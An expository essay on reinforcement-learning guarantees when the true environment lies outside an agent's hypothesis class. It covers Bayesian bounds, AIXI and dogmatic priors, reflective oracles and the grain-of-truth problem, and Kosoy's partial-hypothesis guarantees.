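# Learning guarantees without realizability: exploiting easy-to-compute properties of the environment

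## What does it mean for an environment to be realizable, and what does the assumption buy?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of procedures that learn from data how their surroundings work. Its main results are guarantees, theorems showing that a learner's losses stay below a certain level if the data are generated in a certain way. For agents that act as well as predict, most of these theorems assume realizability, which means that one of the hypotheses about the world that the agent starts with is exactly true. This assumption makes proofs possible, but it is hard to believe for any agent in the physical world, because the world is much larger than the agent and contains other agents as complex as it is. A smaller body of work therefore looks for guarantees that an agent will benefit from any property of its environment that is easy to compute and use, however complex the rest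 of the environment may be.

### The setting

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets up the problem in a very general form. An agent and an environment take turns. At each time step the agent chooses an action from a finite list, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations camera images, and the rewards scores from a human supervisor. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that chooses an action after each history, possibly at random. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of every possible next observation and reward after each history and action. These definitions don't require the environment to be simple or to let the agent recover from mistakes.

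An agent that runs forever may collect infinite total reward, and infinite totals can't be used to compare policies. The usual remedy is to discount rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected discounted reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A γ closer to 1 means a more patient agent. With γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight, while with γ = 0.999 it takes about 4,600 steps to reach the same share.

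A policy's regret in an environment is the value it loses compared with the best policy for that environment. The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a hypothesis class, the set of environments it can represent, and needs one policy that does well in all of them. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which compares the standard theory with a newer one built on incomplete hypotheses, gives the usual criterion. A class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ goes to 1. The limit matters because the agent gives up reward while it explores. When γ is close enough to 1, the reward lost during a thousand steps of exploration has little effect on the policy's value.

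Realizability has two versions. For a learner that must do well in every environment of its class, it means that the true environment is in the class. A Bayesian agent also has a prior, which gives each environment ν a weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to 1. For this agent, realizability means that the true environment has a weight above zero. Game theorists call this second version a "grain of truth" (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019, *Embedded Agency*).

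### Ten bits for all time

Suppose for the moment that the agent only watches while a sequence of symbols x arrives. Each hypothesis ν gives the sequence a probability ν(x). The Bayesian's own probability, usually written ξ(x), is the average of these, weighted by the prior:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)

Every term in the sum is nonnegative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Hence ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x) for every hypothesis ν and every sequence x.

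To turn this into a statement about errors, charge a predictor −log₂ p bits each time a symbol arrives to which it had given probability p. A confident and correct forecast costs next to nothing, and a fifty-fifty forecast costs one bit. Probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total charge (the log loss) is −log₂ of the probability of the whole sequence. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

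log loss of the mixture ≤ log loss of ν + log₂(1/w(ν))

A hypothesis with prior weight 1/1024 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is.

For example, suppose an agent gives weight 1/1024 to the hypothesis "every symbol is 1" and the rest to "every symbol is a fair coin toss". If it then sees a run of ones, it at first predicts much as if the symbols were coin tosses, and its log loss is about one bit per symbol. After ten ones, the two hypotheses have almost equal weight under Bayes' rule, and the total loss is about 9 bits. After twenty, the all-ones hypothesis has 99.9% of the weight. The total loss is then just under 10 bits, and it never reaches 10 however long the run continues.

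The derivation does not assume a true environment, so the inequality holds even if the sequence comes from a source that no hypothesis resembles. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and the weights as trust. The agent shifts its trust towards whichever expert has forecast best, and ends up copying that expert before losing more than log₂(1/w) bits relative to it. On this reading, an agent whose hypotheses are all computer programs is only competing with programs, so it need not assume that the world is one. But the guarantee is relative, which learning theorists call agnostic. If the best hypothesis forecasts no better than a coin, the agent may do 10 bits worse than a coin.

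### When beliefs converge to the truth

Guaranteeing true beliefs, and not just a limit on the damage, requires stronger assumptions. The classic result is David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem on merging of opinions. In Leike's version, the data come from a true distribution P, and any event to which the agent assigns probability zero must also have probability zero under P. Then, with probability 1, the agent's forecasts for all future events converge to those of P. A positive prior weight on P is enough to meet the zero-probability condition, by the same inequality as before.

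"All future events" includes questions about the infinite future, such as whether all ravens are black. No finite number of black ravens proves this hypothesis, but if it is true and the true distribution has positive prior weight, the agent's probability for it goes to 1.

The reason this works also shows where realizability is needed. Because P has prior weight w, the ratio ξ(x)/P(x) can never fall below w as the data accumulate. Because the data come from P, the expected next value of the ratio never exceeds its present value, so the convergence theorem for martingales (processes of roughly this kind) implies that the ratio settles down to a limit. Once it has settled at a positive number, the next symbol hardly changes it, so the agent and P must have given that symbol nearly the same probability. This sketch covers only the next symbol; the full theorem extends the conclusion to the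 whole future. Without the true hypothesis in the class, the argument fails, because no P in the class both keeps the ratio from falling too low and generates the data.

The two versions of realizability differ for an agent that watches a coin of unknown bias. The possible biases form a continuum, and no prior can give positive weight to every one of them, so the true bias may be in the class but have weight zero. Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the share of heads so far, still converges to the true probability of heads on the next toss. But Leike cites a proof that no predictor merges with every such coin in the strong sense of Blackwell and Dubins. For example, the long-run share of heads equals the true bias with probability 1, but an agent with a smooth prior always gives that event probability zero.

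Convergence of beliefs matters even when an agent predicts the next symbol well, because choosing actions requires accurate probabilities, and good predictions don't guarantee those. Leike gives an example. Suppose a coin lands heads one time in three, but the agent believes it lands heads one time in four. When asked to predict each toss, the agent always says tails. Someone who knew the true probability would do the same, so both make the same mistakes. But suppose the agent is offered a bet that pays $2.50 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The bet gains about 17 cents on average, but the agent turns it down because it expects to lose about 12 cents.

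### Why true beliefs do not yet give good actions

The standard test case for action is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which chooses actions to maximise expected reward under a Solomonoff prior over all computable environments. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that a universal computer (one that can run any program) produces output beginning with that sequence when coin tosses supply its program. A given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, so environments with short programs get the most weight, and every computable environment gets some.

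If the true environment is computable, AIXI has its grain of truth and its beliefs merge with the true probabilities. Leike concludes that the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it is following converges to the actual value with probability 1. This guarantee doesn't extend to other policies, because the agent gets no evidence about what would have happened had it acted otherwise, and so it can be wrong about every action it doesn't take.

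This gap can make AIXI perform very badly. AIXI's prior depends on which universal computer defines it, and Leike constructs a bad version called the dogmatic prior. The construction starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It gives every environment a double that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. It then puts nearly all the prior weight, say 99%, on the doubles. While the agent follows the policy, no observation can distinguish an environment from its double, so the agent continues to expect that departing will probably end all reward. The expected value of departing is at most 1% of the maximum, so an agent that expects 2% from doing nothing will keep doing nothing. This happens even though every computable environment has positive prior weight and the agent accurately predicts its own low rewards.

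Reasonable priors can fail too. Laurent Orseau proved that no choice of prior makes a Bayes-optimal agent (one that maximises expected reward under its prior) approach the best achievable value in every computable environment. At some point the agent stops exploring because it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain. If the environment later changes so that an action it no longer tries becomes the better one, the agent never discovers the change.

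Thompson sampling does work, because it explores more than an agent that maximizes expected reward. It draws one environment at random according to the agent's current weights, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the discounted future, and then draws again. Leike proves that its expected shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero in every environment of a countable class. Informally, if the sampled environment predicts too much reward, the agent finds out when the rewards fall short. If it predicts too little, the agent may not find out while following that policy, but it eventually draws a better environment and earns more than the pessimistic one allowed. That eventual draw depends on realizability. There is always a good environment to draw because the true one is in the class and its weight does not go to zero.

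Even this result compares the agent only with the best policy from its present history onwards, so an agent can meet this standard after doing itself irreparable harm. Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows whether AIXI itself acts well without realizability. With realizability, they report that AIXI gets the highest expected reward if the environment is a random draw from the Solomonoff prior. This is close to a tautology, since it is more or less how Hutter defined AIXI.

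### Which classes an agent can learn

Low regret from the start is possible in smaller classes. The simplest is the class of bandits, environments in which the outcome of an action depends only on that action, as with a row of slot machines whose odds never change. An agent can mostly play the machine with the best average payout so far and try the others less and less often. By the law of large numbers, the averages approach the true expected payouts, and regret goes to zero.

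The other standard example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* is the class of finite communicating decision processes. Each environment in this class has a finite number of states, which the agent may observe only in part, and from any state some policy leads to any other with certainty. In both examples, heuristically, mistakes made in a short time do little harm in the long run. This fails for a class that contains traps, which are actions whose harm the agent cannot undo.

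If a learnable class is countable and the prior gives every environment in it positive weight, the Bayes-optimal policies learn the class as γ goes to 1. This is consistent with the dogmatic prior example, because γ was fixed there. Leike notes that an agent with a fixed horizon can get stuck in the same way even in a finite process where it could recover from any mistake. An agent with γ close enough to 1 eventually finds the experiment worthwhile.

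An environment can be learnable and still take a very long time to learn. For processes with S fully visible states and A actions, Leike quotes a bound by Peter Auer and colleagues under which the total reward lost in t steps grows as d·S·√(A·t), up to logarithmic factors, where d measures how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. With 100 states, 4 actions and d = 10, the average loss per step under that formula falls below 0.1 only after about 400 million steps. The bound is a worst case and real learners may do far better, but it grows with the number of states, which is very large in interesting environments.

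Larger hypothesis classes make realizability more plausible but slow learning, and no class in these theorems is large enough to make the assumption unnecessary. The log₂(1/w) bound is the only guarantee that holds for any sequence, but it covers only prediction and compares the agent only with its own hypotheses. This leaves open what can be guaranteed about an agent whose true environment is not among those hypotheses.

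## Why does the real environment fall outside the agent's hypotheses, and what goes wrong then?

According to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory mean that an agent cannot begin by treating every possible environment as equally likely, so it has to start from a smaller class of environments. The real environment may be missing from that class because it is too large to describe, takes too much computation to simulate, or contains the agent itself.

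### A world too large to store

An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it has no room for a fully detailed model of the world. Such a model would have to include all the detail of the agent itself, plus everything else. AIXI escapes this problem only because Hutter placed it outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI is uncomputable while all the environments it considers are computable, so the agent is far more powerful than anything it has to learn about.

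A small agent could store an exact description of a very large world, since a few pages of equations and a list of starting conditions might specify a whole universe. The environment's size alone therefore doesn't put it outside the agent's hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant accept this but add that such an agent could work out the description's consequences only very roughly. This is a serious problem for a Bayesian agent, which must calculate the probability each hypothesis gave to the latest observation to know how much weight to shift between hypotheses.

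### Hypotheses too expensive to run

An agent that plans has to run its hypotheses many times. With four actions and a plan of ten steps, there are about a million action sequences, and a naive planner simulates the environment for each one. In practice, this limits the agent to hypotheses that take little compute to simulate. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research programme on the learning theory of AI alignment, has described the result as a kind of dogmatism. If all of an agent's hypotheses have low computational complexity, the agent is wrongly certain that the world has low complexity too.

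A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that a learner can sometimes identify the true hypothesis without being able to run it. The reader's example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A hidden function applies the same one of two measurements to every graph, either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other or the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. Nobody knows a fast way to compute either number for large graphs in general. But the learner can identify the function by asking about a graph of 100 points that are all joined to each other. The answer is 100 if the function measures joined groups and 1 if it measures unjoined ones.

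A reply in the same discussion grants the point but calls such cases rare and contrived. To restore realizability in this way, someone would have to find a hypothesis class that people can specify in advance, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. In the graph example, the learner knows the true rule after its one question, but it still can't predict the number for a large irregular graph. If its reward depended on those numbers, it would need to act on a less complete rule that takes less computation.

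### An agent that predicts itself

The last obstacle arises when the environment contains the agent or something else that predicts the agent, and more memory and faster computers don't remove it. The main difficulty is knowing the agent's output in advance, not storing its description, since a program can contain a complete copy of its own source code by a standard construction. If an agent could always compute its next action before taking it, it could adopt the policy of doing the opposite, and the prediction would be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to drawing a map of a road that is still being built, when the builders will see the map and build the road so that the map is wrong.

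If agent A predicts agent B by running B's program, and B predicts A the same way, each program keeps running the other and neither finishes. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls an agent's inability to hold a hypothesis more complex than itself "irreflexivity". It argues from this that if Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob. At most one of two agents can model the other exactly, and if they are equals, presumably neither can.

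Demski and Garrabrant argue that assuming realizability for all players in a game at once may be inconsistent, whereas in ordinary machine learning the assumption may be unrealistic but is usually consistent.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists ran into this difficulty early, because they wanted to know whether rational players would learn to play an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. An ε-Nash equilibrium allows such gains up to a small amount ε. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly, each maximising expected reward under their own beliefs. They proved that if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

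This condition is hard to meet because the other players are also choosing best responses to their beliefs. A suitable class of strategies must contain the best responses of players whose hypotheses are that same class. Finding a reasonably large class with this property is called the grain-of-truth problem.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of strategies for which each player's hypotheses include the other's actual strategy. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better in any single round by defecting, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For each number t, the class contains the strategy "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". It also contains the version with no round limit, which defects only after the other player does. A player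 who expects one of these strategies from the opponent should cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then defect just before. Whatever the player's prior over the class, that plan is also in the class. But if tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) is added, the class no longer contains the best response. This is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

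Impossibility theorems then suggested that no large class of hypotheses would work. Many of them are easiest to see in matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose at random with equal probability. Dean Foster and Peyton Young added small random amounts to the rewards. The two sides then almost never have equal expected value for a player, so a rational player has no reason to randomise. But if both players are deterministic and predict each other correctly, one of them loses a round it could have won by showing the other side.

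John Nachbar proved that, in a broad family of repeated games, a class of strategies can't have all of the following properties:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as renaming the actions, never lead outside the class.
- For every random strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random one gives more than some minimum probability.
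- Each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

### Reflective oracles

The most general escape from these theorems uses an oracle, which in computability theory is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't settle by itself. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed an oracle for questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. A question names a program, an input and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p, and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. (It also has some freedom with programs that might run forever without giving an output.)

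This freedom to randomise removes the paradox of the agent that does the opposite of its own prediction. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is when the oracle is allowed to randomise. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle answers every question consistently in this way.

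Leike and colleagues take as their hypothesis class all environments that programs with access to one such oracle can generate. It includes every computable environment. To choose between actions α and β, a Bayesian agent estimates their values V(α) and V(β), each between 0 and 1. It then builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. The answer is yes if α is better and no if β is better. So the agent's optimal policy is itself a program that consults the oracle, and an environment containing other agents of the same kind belongs to the class. Each of them has a grain of truth about all the others. If the two actions have equal value, the oracle may randomise, and this is how agents that only maximise reward can end up playing matching pennies at random.

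*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains how the construction avoids the impossibility theorems. The class lacks the third of Nachbar's properties because it contains random strategies that no deterministic member can imitate. Foster and Young's argument requires rewards disturbed by arbitrary real numbers, and a countable class can't represent all such rewards. The oracle also has freedom in how it answers about programs that never halt, and its answers can shift the agents' beliefs until two actions have exactly equal value.

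As with AIXI, accurate beliefs don't guarantee good play. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies, where one player repeats α, α, β forever and wins two-thirds of the rounds, while the other always plays α and wins one-third. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but both have a dogmatic prior like the one Leike constructs for AIXI, so neither ever risks leaving its routine. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this. In any computable game, even one whose rules the agents don't know, the probability that each agent is within ε of its best response goes to 1.

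The 2016 paper also asserted that purely Bayesian players converge in a known repeated game, as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires. Wyeth and colleagues say the paper didn't prove this or construct the strategy class the proof needs, and they do both. In their version, the players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian.

### One oracle for everyone

All of these results assume that the players consult the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can differ wherever the definition doesn't fix their answers. An opponent who consults no oracle is not a problem, because ordinary computable strategies are in the class. But an opponent who consults a different oracle may fall outside the class, and then the agent's real environment is again outside its hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and say that it is hard to justify for human players.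 They think it is sensible for a single agent that predicts both itself and its surroundings. More speculatively, they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind.

No real agent can have the oracle either, although a computer can approximate it. Leike and colleagues describe a procedure that lists all possible questions and guesses answers to the first k with limited precision. It tests the guesses by running the programs for k steps, then increases k, revising earlier guesses when it finds a contradiction. Every answer eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell when it has. This is what "limit-computable" means in Wyeth and colleagues' title. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents built on reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power. The construction therefore handles self-reference but doesn't help an agent that is too small or too slow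 to represent its world.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, carry the idea further by having the agent predict its own actions along with its observations. Its hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent. Their oracle answers questions about the forecasts of one particular mixture of programs, and those programs can consult the oracle themselves. They prove that such an oracle exists for a wide range of priors, including a Solomonoff-type prior, and that the mixture's forecasts converge to the truth in every universe generated by a program with access to that oracle.

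The new oracle from Meulemans and colleagues avoids one technical problem with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle must assign probabilities to programs that never produce an output, and it does so arbitrarily, which distorts the agent's beliefs. With the new oracle, however, agents can only plan a fixed number of steps ahead, and each oracle is tied to one prior, whereas a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. Anyone who already doubts that all agents share an oracle has more reason to doubt it here, since the agents must in effect share a prior as well.

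### Forecasts that never settle

Without a shared oracle and unlimited computing power, an agent has to manage with hypotheses that are all false. Sometimes this does little harm. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives examples based on Laplace's rule, which after h heads in n tosses gives the next head a probability of

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose an agent believes it is watching a coin of unknown bias and considers all biases equally likely. If heads and tails in fact strictly alternate, its Bayesian forecast for heads converges to 1/2. The agent misses the pattern, but no other bias fits the sequence better.

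The rule does much worse if the runs double in length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. Each run is one toss longer than all the earlier runs together, so the share of heads never settles. When a run ends, about two-thirds of all tosses so far have had its outcome. The agent therefore gives a probability of about 2/3 to an outcome that will not appear at all in the next run. After the run of 64 heads, for example, it has seen 85 heads and 42 tails. Its forecast returns to 1/2 only after 43 more tails, about a third of the way through the next run. As the runs get longer, so do the periods in which the agent favors the wrong outcome.

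The guarantee on log loss still holds in a slightly weaker form. Over the first 127 tosses the agent loses about 120 bits, which is within 4 bits of the best fixed bias. But a forecaster who called every toss fifty-fifty would lose 127 bits, and one who knew the rule would lose none. An opponent who knew the rule could offer an even-money bet on the first toss of every run after the first, and the agent would take the wrong side each time.

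An agent's beliefs can be even less stable than its forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability an agent's weights may oscillate forever, and the same sequence shows how. Suppose the agent has only two hypotheses, one that the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the other that it does so one-third of the time, and starts with equal weight on each. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them.

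| Run just ended | Tosses so far | Laplace's probability that the run continues | Odds, heads-heavy to tails-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 7 | 0.667 | 8 to 1 |
| 8 tails | 15 | 0.647 | 1 to 32 |
| 16 heads | 31 | 0.667 | 2,048 to 1 |
| 32 tails | 63 | 0.662 | 1 to 2,097,152 |

The agent becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis, then almost certain of the other, and grows more confident each time it switches. This can't happen in the realizable case, because the weight of the true hypothesis converges to a positive value.

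Ordinary random tosses can cause the same problem. Suppose the agent keeps the same two hypotheses and the coin is fair. The odds now depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which is a random walk. After 10,000 tosses the difference is typically around 100 in one direction or the other, and a difference of 100 means odds of 2^100 to 1. With probability 1 the difference also changes sign infinitely often, so the agent spends nearly all its time convinced of one of two false hypotheses and keeps switching between them forever.

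Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem in mathematics. No computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so an agent that learns mathematics by updating on proofs has no correct hypothesis to converge to. As it learns more true statements, its beliefs keep fluctuating and never approach reasonable estimates. They add that without realizability an agent may badly misjudge averages, hidden quantities and causes.

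### Low regret inside the class, failure outside it

An agent trained to do well in a broad class of environments can still do badly in others. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example. An agent has two actions, one of which earns less than the other whatever the agent observes. The agent's hypotheses are all bandits, and each observation is 0 or 1. The agent plays the worse action for as long as the observations strictly alternate, and switches permanently to the better action as soon as they don't.

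This policy has very low regret in every bandit. The worst case is a bandit in which 0 and 1 are equally likely after the worse action, so the pattern continues at each step with probability 1/2. The agent then plays the worse action 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times on average. With γ = 0.999, its regret is about 0.2% of what it would lose by playing the worse action forever, and this fraction goes to zero as γ goes to 1. But in an environment where the observations always alternate, the agent plays the worse action forever.

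A little noise in the environment wouldn't help, because the policy can tolerate a few departures from the pattern and still have low regret. A larger class doesn't solve the problem either. A process with two states can produce the alternating sequence, so an agent that learns all finite communicating processes has to handle it. The designer of the bad policy can then pick another trigger, such as a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. Every finite process in the class makes a long stretch of this sequence extremely unlikely, so the policy can fail on it with almost no increase in regret.

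The example is contrived, as the essay acknowledges, because it is hard to see why training would produce an agent with this particular flaw. But it refutes the claim that low regret inside a class implies good behaviour outside it. The square-free numbers follow a simple rule that an environment might well contain, so the failure can't be dismissed as bad luck with a random string. The agent treats the sequence as nearly impossible only because none of its hypotheses can express that rule.

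Requiring the policy to be Bayes-optimal is a natural fix, and it works in a limited setting. Suppose that observations are independent of the agent's actions in every hypothesis, and that at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence a nonzero probability. Then a Bayes-optimal agent never takes an action that is worse than another whatever happens, because switching to the better action would raise its expected reward after any history.

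### A Bayes-optimal agent that believes false promises

The repair fails once the agent thinks its actions might influence what it observes. In the essay's second counterexample, the agent prefers some observations to others, and again one of its actions is always worse in itself. The observations don't depend on its actions, so it should always play the better action. But the observations spell out a message in Morse code, which says that a long run of good observations will follow if the agent plays the worse action until a certain turn. The agent does this, but the good observations never come. The next message contains an apology for the lie and another promise.

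Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Suppose it gives each new promise a 10% chance of being true, however many have already failed. A prior has this effect if its weight on the hypothesis that k promises fail and the next one holds is proportional to 0.9^k, and if no other hypothesis makes such messages likely. Suppose messages arrive at turns 16, 32, 64 and so on. Each contains a request to take the worse action until the next message is due, and a promise of forty good turns for every turn of compliance. One good turn exactly makes up for the loss from one turn of compliance. Without discounting, the agent then expects to gain four units for every unit it gives up.

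Discounting makes the promises unattractive only after a long time. With γ = 0.999, the agent in this example complies until turn 128 and loses about 10% of what it would lose by playing the worse action forever. With γ = 0.9999, it complies until turn 1,024 and again loses about 10%. With γ = 0.99999, it complies until turn 16,384 and loses about 15%. More patient agents believe the promises for longer, so the regret doesn't go to zero as γ goes to 1.

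None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap, because each promise concerns a limited number of turns, which hardly matter when γ is close enough to 1. The hypothesis class is learnable, and the agent's policy is the best one for its prior. The agent does badly only because the real environment, where promises are repeatedly false, is not in the class. Bayes-optimality over a learnable class therefore does not guarantee good behaviour in environments outside that class.

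However, it depends on a strange prior. The agent must think it much more likely that the messages are true than that they mean the reverse and refusing would bring the reward. A prior that favours short programs would not obviously give honest messages so much more weight. The essay leaves open whether an agent with a Solomonoff-style prior, restricted to environments without traps, would always learn to ignore the promises.

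## What would a guarantee based on exploitable properties say?

An agent that can't describe its whole environment may be able to describe part of it. For example, a driver can know that one road is usually clear in the morning without a model of the city's traffic. A guarantee for such an agent would compare its reward with the reward it could get by using this partial knowledge, not with the best possible reward.

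To state the guarantee, treat a property P as the set of all environments that have it, and let C be the class of properties the agent can use. V(P) is the most that a policy knowing only P can secure:

V(P) = max over policies π of min over environments μ in P of the average reward of π in μ

A policy π* satisfies the property guarantee for C if

for every P in C and every μ in P, the average reward of π* in μ is eventually at least V(P)

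up to an error that shrinks to zero. The order of these conditions matters. The designer must choose π* before anyone knows which properties hold, and this one policy must then earn at least V(P) for every P in C that turns out to hold. The rest of the environment can be as complicated as it likes.

If each P contains exactly one environment, V(P) is the best reward possible in that environment, and the guarantee is the usual one for the realizable case. If P contains every environment, V(P) is the reward an agent can guarantee whatever the environment, which is usually none. The useful properties lie between these extremes.

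### What the definition leaves open

The definition leaves open which properties belong in C. They should be easy to act on as well as easy to compute. Suppose an environment displays the product of two large primes at each step and gives a reward of 1 for the correct factors. Anyone can check an answer quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one on an ordinary computer. If the maximum in V(P) covers all policies, V(P) is 1 and no practical agent can reach it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a survey of her research programme, Kosoy therefore looks for hypotheses whose nearly optimal policies are feasible to find.

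An agent can also secure more reward by combining properties than by using either one alone. If it knows only that action A yields an average reward of at least 0.6 on even-numbered steps, it can secure an average of just 0.3 overall. The same is true if it knows only that action B yields an average of at least 0.6 on odd-numbered steps. If it knows both facts, it can alternate between the actions and secure 0.6. A guarantee that covers the two properties separately ensures only 0.3, so the designer has to add their combination to C to get more.

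A designer could also replace the minimum in V(P) with an average over the environments that have P, weighted by a prior. The average is generally higher, but the agent may fall short of it in the environment it faces.

Finally, the definition sets no time limit, and an example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows why a strict one may be impossible. An agent enters a password one bit at a time and earns a reward only if the whole password is right. If it's wrong, the agent has to start again without learning which bits were wrong. An agent that knows a 20-bit password gets in after 20 steps, and the property "this is the password" takes only about 20 bits to state. But an agent without the password needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or more than 10 million steps. So a property can be short to state and easy to exploit, yet very slow to discover. A designer who wants fast learning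 has to leave such properties out of C.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Kosoy's 2018 programme addressed the problem of a universe more complex than the agent by using hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. She represented each hypothesis as a set of environments. She required the learner's guaranteed reward to approach the most that any policy could guarantee across that set as the discount factor γ goes to 1. This is the property guarantee with discounted rewards instead of average rewards.

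For example, an agent facing a process with infinitely many states could divide them into a few cells and pretend that an opponent chooses the exact state within each cell. It then only has to learn a small game. The agent can guarantee at least the same payoff in the real process as it can against the opponent.

Kosoy has called this setting "quasi-realizable" because no hypothesis has to describe the environment fully, but some incomplete hypotheses must be true. She illustrates it with a row of slot machines, one for every number from 0 to 1, each with a fixed payoff. If the payoffs follow a polynomial of degree d, an agent can work out the whole curve by trying d + 1 machines. If the payoffs can follow any curve, trying one machine gives no information about the others, and no method reliably finds the best one.

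In the quasi-realizable version, each hypothesis is only a claim that the payoffs never fall below a particular polynomial. The agent must eventually earn at least as much as any true hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy suggests that it always take the most optimistic lower bound its observations haven't yet refuted, and play the machine where that bound is highest.

If the lower bounds are straight lines, the agent only needs to try the machines at 0 and 1. Suppose the machine at 0 pays 0.3 and the machine at 1 pays 0.5. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so no true lower bound can exceed 0.5 anywhere, and the agent can play the machine at 1 from then on. Some machine in the middle may pay 0.9, but the guarantee doesn't require the agent to find it. Kosoy expected fast convergence for other low-degree polynomials too, though she hadn't derived a rate.

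### Why an average over possible worlds is not enough

A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over its prior, but it can still fail completely in some environments. An agent with an average regret of 0.001 may lose everything in an environment with a prior weight of 1/1024.

Kosoy therefore wants a frequentist guarantee, one that holds in each environment separately. Her main reason is that we observe only one universe, and it isn't among the agent's hypotheses. Good average performance over imaginary universes doesn't explain why an agent would do well in this one. She also proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. By this definition, a guarantee for each hypothesis shows which facts an agent can learn and how much data it needs.

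Kosoy also takes evolution as a hint that some general guarantee underlies intelligence. Our ancestors evolved to gather berries and escape lions, yet their descendants write code and design rockets. This argument is weaker than the others, because human versatility might come from a large collection of separate tricks, each useful for many tasks. In that case there may be no single theorem behind it.

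### Competing with the best hypothesis available

The established way to handle a class with no true member is an agnostic guarantee, like the log-loss bound for Bayesian prediction. For an agent that acts for T steps, Kosoy gives the general form as

regret ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + c · T · (distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis)

where c is a constant. Dividing by T shows what happens per step. The cost of learning fades away, but a loss proportional to the distance remains forever.

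Such guarantees work very well for classification, where a learner sees labelled examples and must label new ones. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) describes the theory as more or less complete. With two labels, a learner can get close to the best classifier in a class, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. The learner can simply choose the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on its sample, and hardly any method needs less data.

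In this setting, dropping realizability requires surprisingly little extra data. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2022) shows how to turn any learner that assumes the class contains a true hypothesis into one that doesn't. The method takes some unlabelled examples and runs the original learner on every labelling that the class allows. One of these labellings matches the best classifier in the class, so the run on that labelling probably produces a classifier close to it. The method then tests all the resulting classifiers on fresh labelled data and keeps the best. With 20 examples there may be a million classifiers to compare, but the data needed for the test grows only with the logarithm of that number. Computing time may increase far more, since the method may need all million runs.

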